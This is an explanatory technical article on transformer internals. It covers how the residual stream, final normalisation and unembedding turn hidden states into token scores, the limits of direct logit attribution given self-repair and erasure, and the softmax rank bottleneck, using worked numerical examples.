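# The residual stream and the unembedding: how a transformer's late layers turn hidden states into token scores

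## What is the residual stream?

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token can be a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. The set of all tokens a model can handle is its vocabulary, and its size is written |V|. Most large language models today are decoder-only transformers, which are stacks of similar layers where each position in the text can use information from earlier positions but not later ones.

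The model keeps a vector of d numbers at every position, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is a state. After the last layer, a final norm rescales the state, and a single matrix, the unembedding, turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Interpretability researchers often find that states in late layers appear to occupy few dimensions. One possible interpretation is that the model has stopped processing meaning and started preparing its output.

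### One token's path

The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one vector of length d for each token in the vocabulary. For the last token in the text "The capital of France is", the model looks up the vector for "is", which becomes the first state, $x^0$. It is the same vector in every sentence that contains this token. Older models also added a vector for the position. Modern ones typically use rotary position embeddings, which act inside attention and add nothing to the stream at the start (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

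Each layer then applies two blocks. Attention comes first, and it is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector from the state at position i and a key vector from the state at each position j up to i. It takes the dot product of the query with each key: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a large number when they point the same way. After some rescaling, softmax turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The head then writes

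$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,\bar{x}_j$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the normalised state at position j. The matrix $W_V$ squeezes that state into a much shorter vector, often 64 or 128 numbers, and $W_O$ maps it back up to d. At "is", some head might put most of its weight on "France" and bring over information about the country.

The second block is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network), which works on each position separately:

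$$m_i=W_{\text{out}}\,g(W_{\text{in}}\bar{x}_i)=\sum_u n_u\,w_u$$

Here $g$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. Each entry $n_u$ of the result is the activation of one neuron, and $w_u$, a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, is the direction in which that neuron writes. Many recent models use a gated variant with an extra matrix, which changes how $n_u$ is computed but not how a neuron writes.

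### The final state as a sum

Both blocks add their output to what is already there. So after L layers the state at our position is

$$x^L=x^0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h}h^{l,h}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}m^l$$

that is, the embedding plus everything that any head or MLP has written at that position since. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, build their whole account of transformer internals on this equation. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers, it comes to 193 vectors: one embedding, 96 attention writes and 96 MLP writes.

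The equation is exact, but it describes only one run of the model. The vector that layer 40 adds depends on the state it reads, which includes the vectors added by layers 1 to 39. Removing an early term would therefore change many later terms too, so you can't determine what the model would have done without a vector by subtracting it from the sum.

The sum also depends on where the model normalises. Early transformers normalised the output of each block, which repeatedly rescaled the running total. Modern ones normalise a copy just before each block reads it, without rescaling the stream itself. As a side effect, the hidden state's norm grows with depth while every block's output is added with a weight of one, so each layer's share of the total shrinks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains.

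### Reading, writing and virtual weights

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) did much to popularize the term "residual stream" and described the stream as a communication channel. The stream itself does no processing. A component reads from it by multiplying the state by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. Layers can read information written many layers earlier, so layer 30 can read something that layer 2 wrote.

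The algebra is short. Suppose an early layer has activations a and write matrix $W_O$, and a later layer has read matrix $W_I$. Leaving normalisation aside, the later layer receives

$$W_I(x+W_Oa)=W_Ix+(W_IW_O)\,a$$

Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_IW_O$ virtual weights. These weights act like a direct connection between the two layers, and their form is the same however many layers lie between them, since those layers only add further terms to x. For two MLP neurons, the relevant entry of the product is the dot product of the direction the early neuron writes to and the direction the late neuron reads from. If these directions are at right angles, the early neuron has no direct effect on the late one.

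The longest such connection runs from the embedding straight to the unembedding, with virtual weights $W_UW_E$. This is a table with one row and one column per token, and it can only express which tokens tend to follow a given token. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Because the stream is wide, different layers can use different subspaces (sets of directions) of it without disturbing each other. What a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer cancels it. The 2021 paper reports MLP neurons whose write direction is close to the negative of their read direction. These neurons may erase the information they read, though the same pattern would fit neurons that delete information only under certain conditions.

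Space in the stream is probably scarce, because the neurons that use it far outnumber its dimensions. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain about 100 neurons per dimension that can write to the stream, and the later layers contain about as many that can read from it.

### What is linear and what is not

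The residual stream is a linear channel, but the components attached to it are not linear as a whole. Adding and multiplying by a read or write matrix are linear operations, while three other operations are nonlinear.

Attention patterns are one source of nonlinearity, because each score comes from a product of two states and softmax then makes every weight depend on all the other scores. If you freeze the weights $A_{ij}$ at the values they took on a given text, the rest of the head is linear in the states it reads, and much of the 2021 analysis relies on this.

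You can use virtual weights to calculate exactly how an early write changes the input to an MLP neuron, but the neuron then applies the nonlinear function g, so you can't trace the effect through a chain of MLPs by multiplying weight matrices. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by studying attention-only models with at most two layers, and they called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work. The algebra of the residual stream also applies to large models, but their findings about particular heads need separate evidence there.

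Normalisation is the mildest of the three. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the d entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and other models use, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. Subtracting the mean is linear, and the next weight matrix can absorb the gains, so the only nonlinear step is dividing by a single number. Because that number depends on the whole state, a write of fixed size has less effect on the component reading the state when the other writes are large.

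### No special axis, at least on paper

The d entries of a state invite the question of what entry 512 means. In principle it means nothing in particular. Take any rotation R of the d-dimensional space, so that $R^\top R=I$. Replace every write matrix $W_O$ by $RW_O$ and every read matrix $W_I$ by $W_IR^\top$. Every product of the two is unchanged:

$$W_IR^\top RW_O=W_IW_O$$

The new model computes the same function with completely different coordinates. This change of coordinates doesn't work inside an MLP, because the activation function g acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special. MLP activations are therefore said to have a privileged basis, unlike the residual stream.

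Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a model with 200 million parameters and d = 1280. They used a norm with a single gain, so that rotation would be an exact symmetry, and then rotated all the weights at random. The loss hardly changed from its initial value of about 3.02, and it changed more when they trained with a different random seed.

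Yet trained models do have unusual coordinates. In the baseline model, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values at some point. The researchers measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when there are more extreme values. The states scored far above 3, and randomly rotating them lowered the score to almost exactly 3. Models did not need these axes to learn, since those that used a different rotation at every read and write learned just as well. After ruling out the norm and rounding errors, the researchers provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and so depends on the choice of coordinate axes.

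Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) later supported them in *From Attention to Activation*. They trained GPT-2-style models with different optimisers and found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent also gave the worst model, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. Their stronger evidence is that a variant of Adam that works in a rotated basis removed the outliers with no loss of performance. So the large coordinates are real, and they seem to be a by-product of training rather than something the architecture requires. They matter for counting dimensions because a handful of them can account for most of the variance in a set of states.

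### More features than dimensions

The units of meaning might be directions in the stream rather than single coordinates. Researchers usually work on the assumption that a feature, meaning a property of the text such as "this is French", corresponds to a direction, and that a state is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present.

Only d directions can be mutually at right angles. But a high-dimensional space has room for vastly more directions that are *nearly* at right angles, and a network that accepts a little interference can use them. This is superposition: more features than dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed it in small networks that squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it:

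$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when all features were always active. Once features became sparse (mostly zero), it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs whose two features pointed in opposite directions.

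Sparsity matters because features that share dimensions can interfere when they are on together. For example, five features can be represented in a plane as arrows of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighbours then have a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbours have one of −0.81. With the bias b set to −0.31, a single active feature has an output of 0.69, and the other four outputs are correctly zero. But if two non-neighbours are on, each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is below zero, so both outputs are zero. The feature between them is off but has an output of 0.31, so the scheme works only if such collisions are rare.

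These were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which results would generalise to real networks. Superposition in the residual stream is a hypothesis that would explain how so many neurons share so few dimensions.

### Models without a plain sum

Some recent models have dropped the single stream. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with several parallel streams, stacked as the rows of a matrix X, and the update

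$$X_{l+1}=B_lX_l+C_l\,F_l(A_lX_l)$$

where $F_l$ is an ordinary layer, $A_l$ blends the streams into one input, $C_l$ spreads the output back over them and $B_l$ mixes them. The design comes from Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, who found that with unrestricted mixing the signal in a 27-billion-parameter model could be amplified up to 3,000-fold. Their remedy was to make $B_l$ non-negative, with every row and column summing to one. A consequence is that mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. That total is therefore still the starting value plus all later writes, each multiplied by a number that varies with the layer and the text.

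Attention Residuals, from the team behind the Kimi models, give each block its own softmax-weighted mixture of earlier outputs (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026), so no single running total feeds every layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) reports that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. The equations above for the final state and virtual weights hold for the single-stream design.

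### The remaining tools

The unembedding produces scores called logits, which softmax turns into probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them.

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_v p_v\log(p_v/q_v)$, to compare two probability distributions p and q over the vocabulary. It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under p. Swapping p and q can change the value. With p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), the divergence is 0.51, and with the two swapped it is 0.37.

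The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. A head's combined matrix $W_OW_V$ is d by d, but it first maps its input to the head's shorter internal vector, so with a head size of 64 its rank is at most 64.

Singular value decomposition factors any matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, the columns of $U$ are the matching output directions, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the gain for each pair, called its singular value. The rank is the number of nonzero gains. In practice, many gains are small but nonzero, so even a full-rank matrix can produce very little output for inputs along the corresponding directions.

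A component's weight matrix describes what it can read or write, but not where the states lie. The covariance matrix describes how the states are spread around their mean $\mu$. It is the average of $(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top$ over many states $x$. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the states along one of them. If three eigenvalues out of 4,096 account for nearly all the variance, the states vary little along the remaining directions. Those directions can still carry information, because a feature that is rare or small in scale contributes little variance.

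A linear probe can check for such a feature. It is a classifier that computes $w\cdot x+b$ from a state $x$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted on labelled examples, such as sentences in the past and present tense. If it predicts the label well on new text, one dot product can extract that information from the state. A probe cannot show whether the model's own later layers extract it. Testing that requires changing the state and seeing whether the output changes.

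## How does the final state become token scores?

The model normalises the final state and multiplies it by the unembedding, which gives a logit for every token:

$$\text{logits}=W_U\,\text{norm}(x^L)$$

The final norm is usually one of two functions. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_i x_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^2}$$

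Llama models and many others use RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\rho}\odot\gamma,\qquad \rho=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Training sets the gains γ and the bias β. Implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. We call the divisor (σ or ρ) the norm's scale, s.

In RMSNorm, dividing by s gives every final state the same length, $\sqrt d$ (64 when d = 4,096), before the gains are applied. Doubling every entry of the state would therefore leave the logits unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues describe LayerNorm as doing the same rescaling after projecting the state onto the directions perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1). With either method, a model can't make its predictions more confident just by making its final state longer.

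The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$. The token's logit is the dot product of this row with the normalised state, so for a given direction, a longer row gives a logit of larger magnitude.

### A worked example

Take a model with four dimensions, a three-token vocabulary, RMSNorm, and gains of one. The text is "The capital of France is". At the last position the embedding writes (1, 0, 1, 0), attention writes (0, 2, 0, 0) and the MLP writes (2, 0, −1, 0). The final state is their sum, (3, 2, 0, 0). Its scale is

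$$s=\sqrt{\tfrac{9+4+0+0}{4}}\approx1.80$$

The rows of the unembedding are (1, 1, 0, 0) for "Paris", (1, 0, 1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 1, 1, 0) for "the". Their dot products with the state are 5, 3 and 2, and dividing by 1.80 gives logits of 2.77, 1.66 and 1.11. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.66, 0.22 and 0.12.

Paris is about three times as likely as Rome because the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

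$$\frac{p_a}{p_b}=e^{\,\text{logit}_a-\text{logit}_b}$$

Here the two logits differ by 1.11, so one token is $e^{1.11}\approx3.0$ times as probable as the other. Because only differences between logits affect the probabilities, a contribution to a single logit means little on its own. Researchers therefore either subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary or take the difference between two tokens' logits.

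Because the state is a sum, you can multiply each write by the rows separately and divide by the same 1.80:

| Write | Paris | Rome | the | Paris − Rome | Paris − the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.55 | 1.11 | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0 |
| Attention | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0 |
| MLP | 1.11 | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.55 | 1.66 |
| Total | 2.77 | 1.66 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.66 |

The embedding puts Rome's score 0.55 above Paris's, but attention and the MLP add 1.11 and 0.55 in the other direction, so Paris scores higher. If you compare Paris with "the" instead, attention contributes nothing and the MLP accounts for the whole difference. How much attention contributed to predicting Paris therefore depends on which token you compare it with.

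### Tying the unembedding to the embedding

Some models, including GPT-2, use the same vector for each token's input and output, so $W_U=W_E^\top$. This is called weight tying, and it saves memory, especially in small models. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so a separate unembedding would add about 39 million weights to the model's 124 million.

Tying also changes how the vectors are trained. An untied input vector gets a training signal only when its token appears in the input, whereas every row of the unembedding gets one at every position, because softmax normalizes over the whole vocabulary. In a tied model, one vector receives both signals and has to work for both input and output.

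The direct path from embedding to unembedding also becomes more limited. Its table of scores, $W_UW_E$, becomes $W_E^\top W_E$, which is symmetric. Ignoring the norm, the score for "Obama" after "Barack" must then equal the score for "Barack" after "Obama". Text isn't symmetric in this way, so the attention and MLP writes have to correct for this. The diagonal holds the squared length of each token's vector, which tends to favour repeating the current token.

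In an untied model, the embedding and unembedding matrices can use different directions. Elhage and colleagues looked for the main directions of the two matrices together and found some that both used and some that only one used. They also warn against taking the name "unembedding" literally. The matrix helps predict the next token, so there is no reason for it to be the inverse of the embedding, which represents the current one.

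The example model uses separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The vector its embedding adds to the residual stream is identical to the unembedding row for "Rome", so if the two matrices were tied, the current token would have been "Rome" rather than "is".

### Direct logit attribution

The split in the table works for any model with a single residual stream. If c runs over everything written at the last position, then

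$$\text{logit}_a-\text{logit}_b=\sum_c\frac{(w_a-w_b)\cdot(\gamma\odot c)}{s}$$

Each term is the direct logit attribution of one component. With LayerNorm, you first center each component's output by subtracting the mean of its entries. The bias β adds a fixed term that isn't attributed to any component.

A component can be a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron. A head's output is a sum over positions, so you can also split its contribution by source token and measure, for example, how much came from "France". The method is popular largely because all of this takes one run of the model and no training.

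This split describes a single run, as does the sum of writes it comes from. A component's term can differ from the change you would see if you removed the component.

### The scale moves too

Deleting the MLP's write from the example lowers the Paris–Rome difference from 1.11 to 0.82. This drop of 0.29 is about half the MLP's attribution of 0.55, even though no other component changed its write. The remaining state is (1, 2, 1, 0), which has a scale of 1.22 instead of 1.80. Dividing by the smaller scale raises the remaining difference from 0.55 to 0.82.

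Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the size of this error in GPT-2 Small. They computed each attention head's direct logit attribution for the correct next token. They then subtracted the head's write from the final state, recomputed the norm, and measured how much that token's logit changed. Over 1,000 sequences from the Pile, a large collection of training text, the average gap between the attribution and the actual change was 49% of the average size of the actual change, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

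They then replaced the scale in every LayerNorm with a constant, one norm at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements. This made the gap exactly zero, as expected from the algebra. The new models predicted text almost as well as the originals but were overconfident, partly because some neurons normally regulate confidence by changing the scale. These experiments covered only GPT-2 models. The same problem exists with RMSNorm, though the size of the error may differ in newer models.

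### Effects that pass through later layers

Direct logit attribution counts only what a component writes at the last position. In the text about France, everything the layers compute at the position of "France" has an attribution of zero. If a head at "is" then copies that information over, the whole effect is attributed to the head, including the part that earlier MLPs computed at "France". The same happens at a single position when a later layer uses what an early layer wrote.

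Researchers measure a component's contribution to the token scores by ablation. They replace the component's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation), then run the rest of the model on the altered state. The change in the model's output is the total effect. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep their original outputs. Direct logit attribution approximates the direct effect by also holding the normalization scale fixed.

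In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer DeepMind model, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so ranking layers by direct logit attribution would have missed how heavily the prediction depended on them.

### Writes that later layers cancel

A component can also have a large attribution but little effect on the output. Suppose an early head adds x to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7x. The head's attribution is x, but removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda (2024) use this example to explain erasure in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

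In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that certain heads in a four-layer model consistently remove what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. The attributions for the two groups of heads are then misleading, because they treat a write and its removal as separate contributions.

Many newer models show something similar. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the total writes of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average was around −0.2. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a similarity as low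 as −0.1. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on the earlier layer's write and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match, so the two writes don't oppose each other by chance. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. In the models that had it, it was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, so attributions for middle layers are more exposed to this problem than attributions for late ones. However, the study compared whole writes and did not measure how much of the reversed part would have reached the logits.

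### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also remove something that later layers depend on.

Later layers were making up for the loss. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 increased its contribution to the same token while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the top token's logit, also lowered it less. When middle layers were ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout can't be necessary for this compensation, since Chinchilla 7B was trained without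 it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and one earlier guess was that this teaches models to keep backups.

These results came from factual prompts and the removal of entire layers. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and removing the head raised the logit.

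Some of the repair involved no component at all. In Pythia models attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so nothing except the final norm comes after a head in the last layer, yet those heads showed self-repair too. If S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

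where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. The formula also applies to logit differences. For the deleted MLP in the example, S/S′ is 1.47, which gives 0.47 × 1.11 − 1.47 × 0.55 ≈ −0.29, the drop calculated earlier. Subtracting ΔDE leaves the self-repair, (S/S′ − 1)(logit + ΔDE). It is positive whenever the scale shrinks and the remaining logit, logit + ΔDE, is above zero. In the example it is 0.47 × 0.55 ≈ 0.26. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the scale shrinks because a head that promotes the right token often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing it shortens the state.

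They estimate that the norm accounts for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers after limiting each value to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. They also advise against treating the figure as precise.

### Where the repair comes from

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out a full account of the damage for one task. The prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the score is the logit of Mary minus the logit of John. Certain heads retrieve the right name. Others, known as copy-suppression heads, attend to the name that the model already favours and lower its logit. After ablating retrieval heads, the researchers wrote the fall in the score as

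$$H=D-R-B-N$$

D is the direct contribution lost when the heads are ablated. R is the part that returns because copy-suppression heads subtract less, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the changed normalization scale. When the ten strongest retrieval heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from R, 0.51 from B, and the remaining 0.14 or so from N.

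Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the same loss of 0.5 logits and found that the amount of repair changed with model size. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the repair slightly exceeded the loss, and the score ended 0.05 logits above its original value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the score ended 0.38 logits below its original value. One reason is that copy-suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the intact small model but only 0.2 in the intact large one, so the large model could recover less by reducing that suppression.

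For this task, direct logit attribution predicts the effect of an ablation better in the larger Pythia models than in the small ones that researchers often study. This trend may not hold for all models. Pythia-6.9B recovered only about a third of a comparable loss, while McGrath and colleagues saw 70% recovery in a model of nearly the same size, though they used different prompts and removed whole layers. The large Pythia models still had active backups. When Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads of the 12B model at their original outputs, the damage grew by another 0.30 logits.

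### Is it really repair?

The word "repair" suggests that a component detects damage and compensates for it. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple circuits that ablation can't distinguish. Both have the output y = x + f, which stays the same when x is set to zero. In an erasure circuit, f is always −x, so y is always zero. In a true backup circuit, f is zero when x is present and takes x's original value when x is removed.

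Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair is of the erasure kind. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they changed their activation in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) to the value it takes for a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much a later component r contributed to the verdict:

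$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope, unrelated to the norm's gains. A straight line fitted the data well and also predicted steps left out of the fit, whereas the response of a backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The components with negative slopes push against the core neurons all the time, and they push less when the core signal is weakened.

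Changes in scale explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because one comes from swapping the activations of a few neurons and the other from replacing whole heads' outputs. The main evidence also comes from a single true/false task, and the researchers chose the later components because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The proportion of opposing components could be quite different in an unselected sample.

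*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) seems to support the opposite view. It describes dormant backup components that can look irrelevant in the intact model, and it finds them by removing a first set of components and checking which others become more important. Its experiments include the name-retrieval task and eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

The two findings are compatible. In the intact model λ is 1, so a component contributes $\text{own}_r+\gamma_r$. If the two terms cancel, its contribution is near zero even though it responds strongly to the core signal. Some backups may still work like a switch, because three of the ten name-retrieval heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 Small did not follow the straight line. In either case, a direct logit attribution near zero is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

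## What can the output layer not express?

The output layer can't produce every possible set of token scores, because it computes |V| logits from only d numbers. Write $\bar{x}$ for the normalised final state and $u_1,\dots,u_d$ for the columns of $W_U$. Then

$$W_U\bar{x}=\bar{x}_1u_1+\bar{x}_2u_2+\dots+\bar{x}_du_d$$

Every vector of logits is a weighted sum of the unembedding matrix's d columns, so all of them lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions inside the |V|-dimensional space of scores. Qwen3-8B has d = 4,096 and an unembedding with 151,936 rows, so its logits occupy at most 2.7% of the available dimensions.

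This limit comes from the shape of the matrix and holds however many dimensions the states occupy. If the final states of Qwen3-8B filled all 4,096 dimensions, the logits would still vary along at most 4,096. If the states varied along only twenty, the logits would vary along at most twenty, but that tighter limit would come from the states rather than the output layer. Only measurement can show how many dimensions the states use.

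### From logits to log-probabilities

Softmax gives token v the log-probability $\log p_v=w_v\cdot\bar{x}-\log Z$, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Z changes from text to text but is the same for every token. Now take N texts and stack their log-probabilities as the rows of a matrix:

$$\log P=\bar{X}W_U^\top-z\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The rows of $\bar{X}$ are the N normalised states, z lists the N values of log Z, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of |V| ones. The first term has rank at most d and the second has rank one, so their sum has rank at most d + 1, even for millions of texts. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) showed what this bound means for language models.

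You can also read the bound as a list of equations that the probabilities satisfy after every text. Choose one weight $c_v$ per token so that $\sum_v c_v=0$ and $\sum_v c_vw_v=0$. Substituting the formula for $\log p_v$ gives

$$\sum_v c_v\log p_v=0$$

whatever the state is. The two conditions amount to d + 1 equations in |V| unknowns, which leaves at least |V| − d − 1 independent choices of weights. For Qwen3-8B that is 147,839 equations, and nothing the earlier layers compute can break any of them.

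### Four tokens on a square

The smallest interesting case has d = 2 and four tokens, whose rows in the unembedding are the corners of a square: A (1, 1), B (1, −1), C (−1, −1) and D (−1, 1). Leave out the final norm, so that the state can be any pair (a, b). The logits are then

$$A:\ a+b\qquad B:\ a-b\qquad C:\ -a-b\qquad D:\ -a+b$$

The logits of A and C add up to zero, and so do those of B and D. Since each probability is the exponential of a logit divided by Z,

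$$p(A)\,p(C)=\frac{1}{Z^2}=p(B)\,p(D)$$

This is the single equation that the counting rule predicts, since 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. Three states show what it allows:

| State | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.964 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| (2, 0) | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model can give nearly all the probability to one token or split it between two neighbouring corners, but it can't split it that way between two opposite corners. The product p(A)·p(C) equals 1/Z², and Z is at least 4, so the product is at most 1/16 and at least one of the two probabilities is 0.25 or less. If A and C each follow some text half the time, the model's average loss there is log Z, which is smallest at the state (0, 0). In that state each token gets a probability of 0.25, so B and D together get half of the probability although neither ever follows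 the text.

The limit also applies to the order of the tokens. On the square, the token opposite the most likely one always comes last, so only 8 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. Other arrangements of four rows in two dimensions allow at most 12 (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022, *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*). Some tokens may never rank first. If a fifth token has the row (0.5, 0), which lies inside the square, its logit is a weighted average of the corners' logits, so it can never exceed the largest of them.

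Grivas and colleagues searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for tokens that can never receive the highest score. They found none in the language models, but 13 of the translation models had some, mostly rare or garbled vocabulary entries. A token has this limitation when its row in the unembedding matrix lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, which is unlikely in hundreds of dimensions.

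The same equation holds whenever the four rows form a parallelogram, and something like this does occur in real vocabularies. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "woman" and "man". If the row for "king" minus the row for "man" equals the row for "queen" minus the row for "woman", then p(king)·p(woman) = p(queen)·p(man).

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, looked for this effect in GPT-2. One of their texts describes a jester debating whether to bow to the king or the woman first, and stops just before his choice. "King" and "woman" should each have a probability of about 0.4. They report that GPT-2 gave "woman" 0.5, "queen" 0.2 and "man" 0.1. If the rows for these four words formed an exact parallelogram, "king" would have a probability of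 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.04, which is consistent with its absence from the top three. But the rows of a trained model form a parallelogram only roughly, so one such text can't establish that the output layer caused the mistake.

### Does language need more dimensions?

Whether the rank bound matters depends on the true next-token probabilities. Yang and colleagues proved that if the matrix of true log-probabilities has a rank above d + 1, a model of width d must give incorrect probabilities after at least one text, however powerful its other layers are. They named this limit the softmax bottleneck.

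"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" offers the claim that language exceeds the rank bound as a hypothesis, since nobody knows the true probabilities needed to prove it. The paper first argues that predictions depend on context in subtle ways. The word "north" often precedes "korea" in international news but rarely in a textbook on American history. It also argues that a few hundred basic meanings probably can't generate all others by weighted addition and subtraction, as a low rank would imply.

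To fix this, they computed several softmax distributions, each from its own vector, and averaged the probabilities. On the square, an equal mixture of the states (2, 2) and (−2, −2) gives A and C 0.482 each. Averaging the two states before the softmax gives (0, 0) and brings back the uniform distribution, so the gain comes from averaging after the softmax. In a recurrent model with about 22 million parameters, the mixture lowered perplexity on a standard test from 57.3 to 54.4. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a value of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

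These were small recurrent networks from 2017, a few hundred dimensions wide. The mixture could also have helped for reasons unrelated to rank, so the improvement is weak evidence about language itself.

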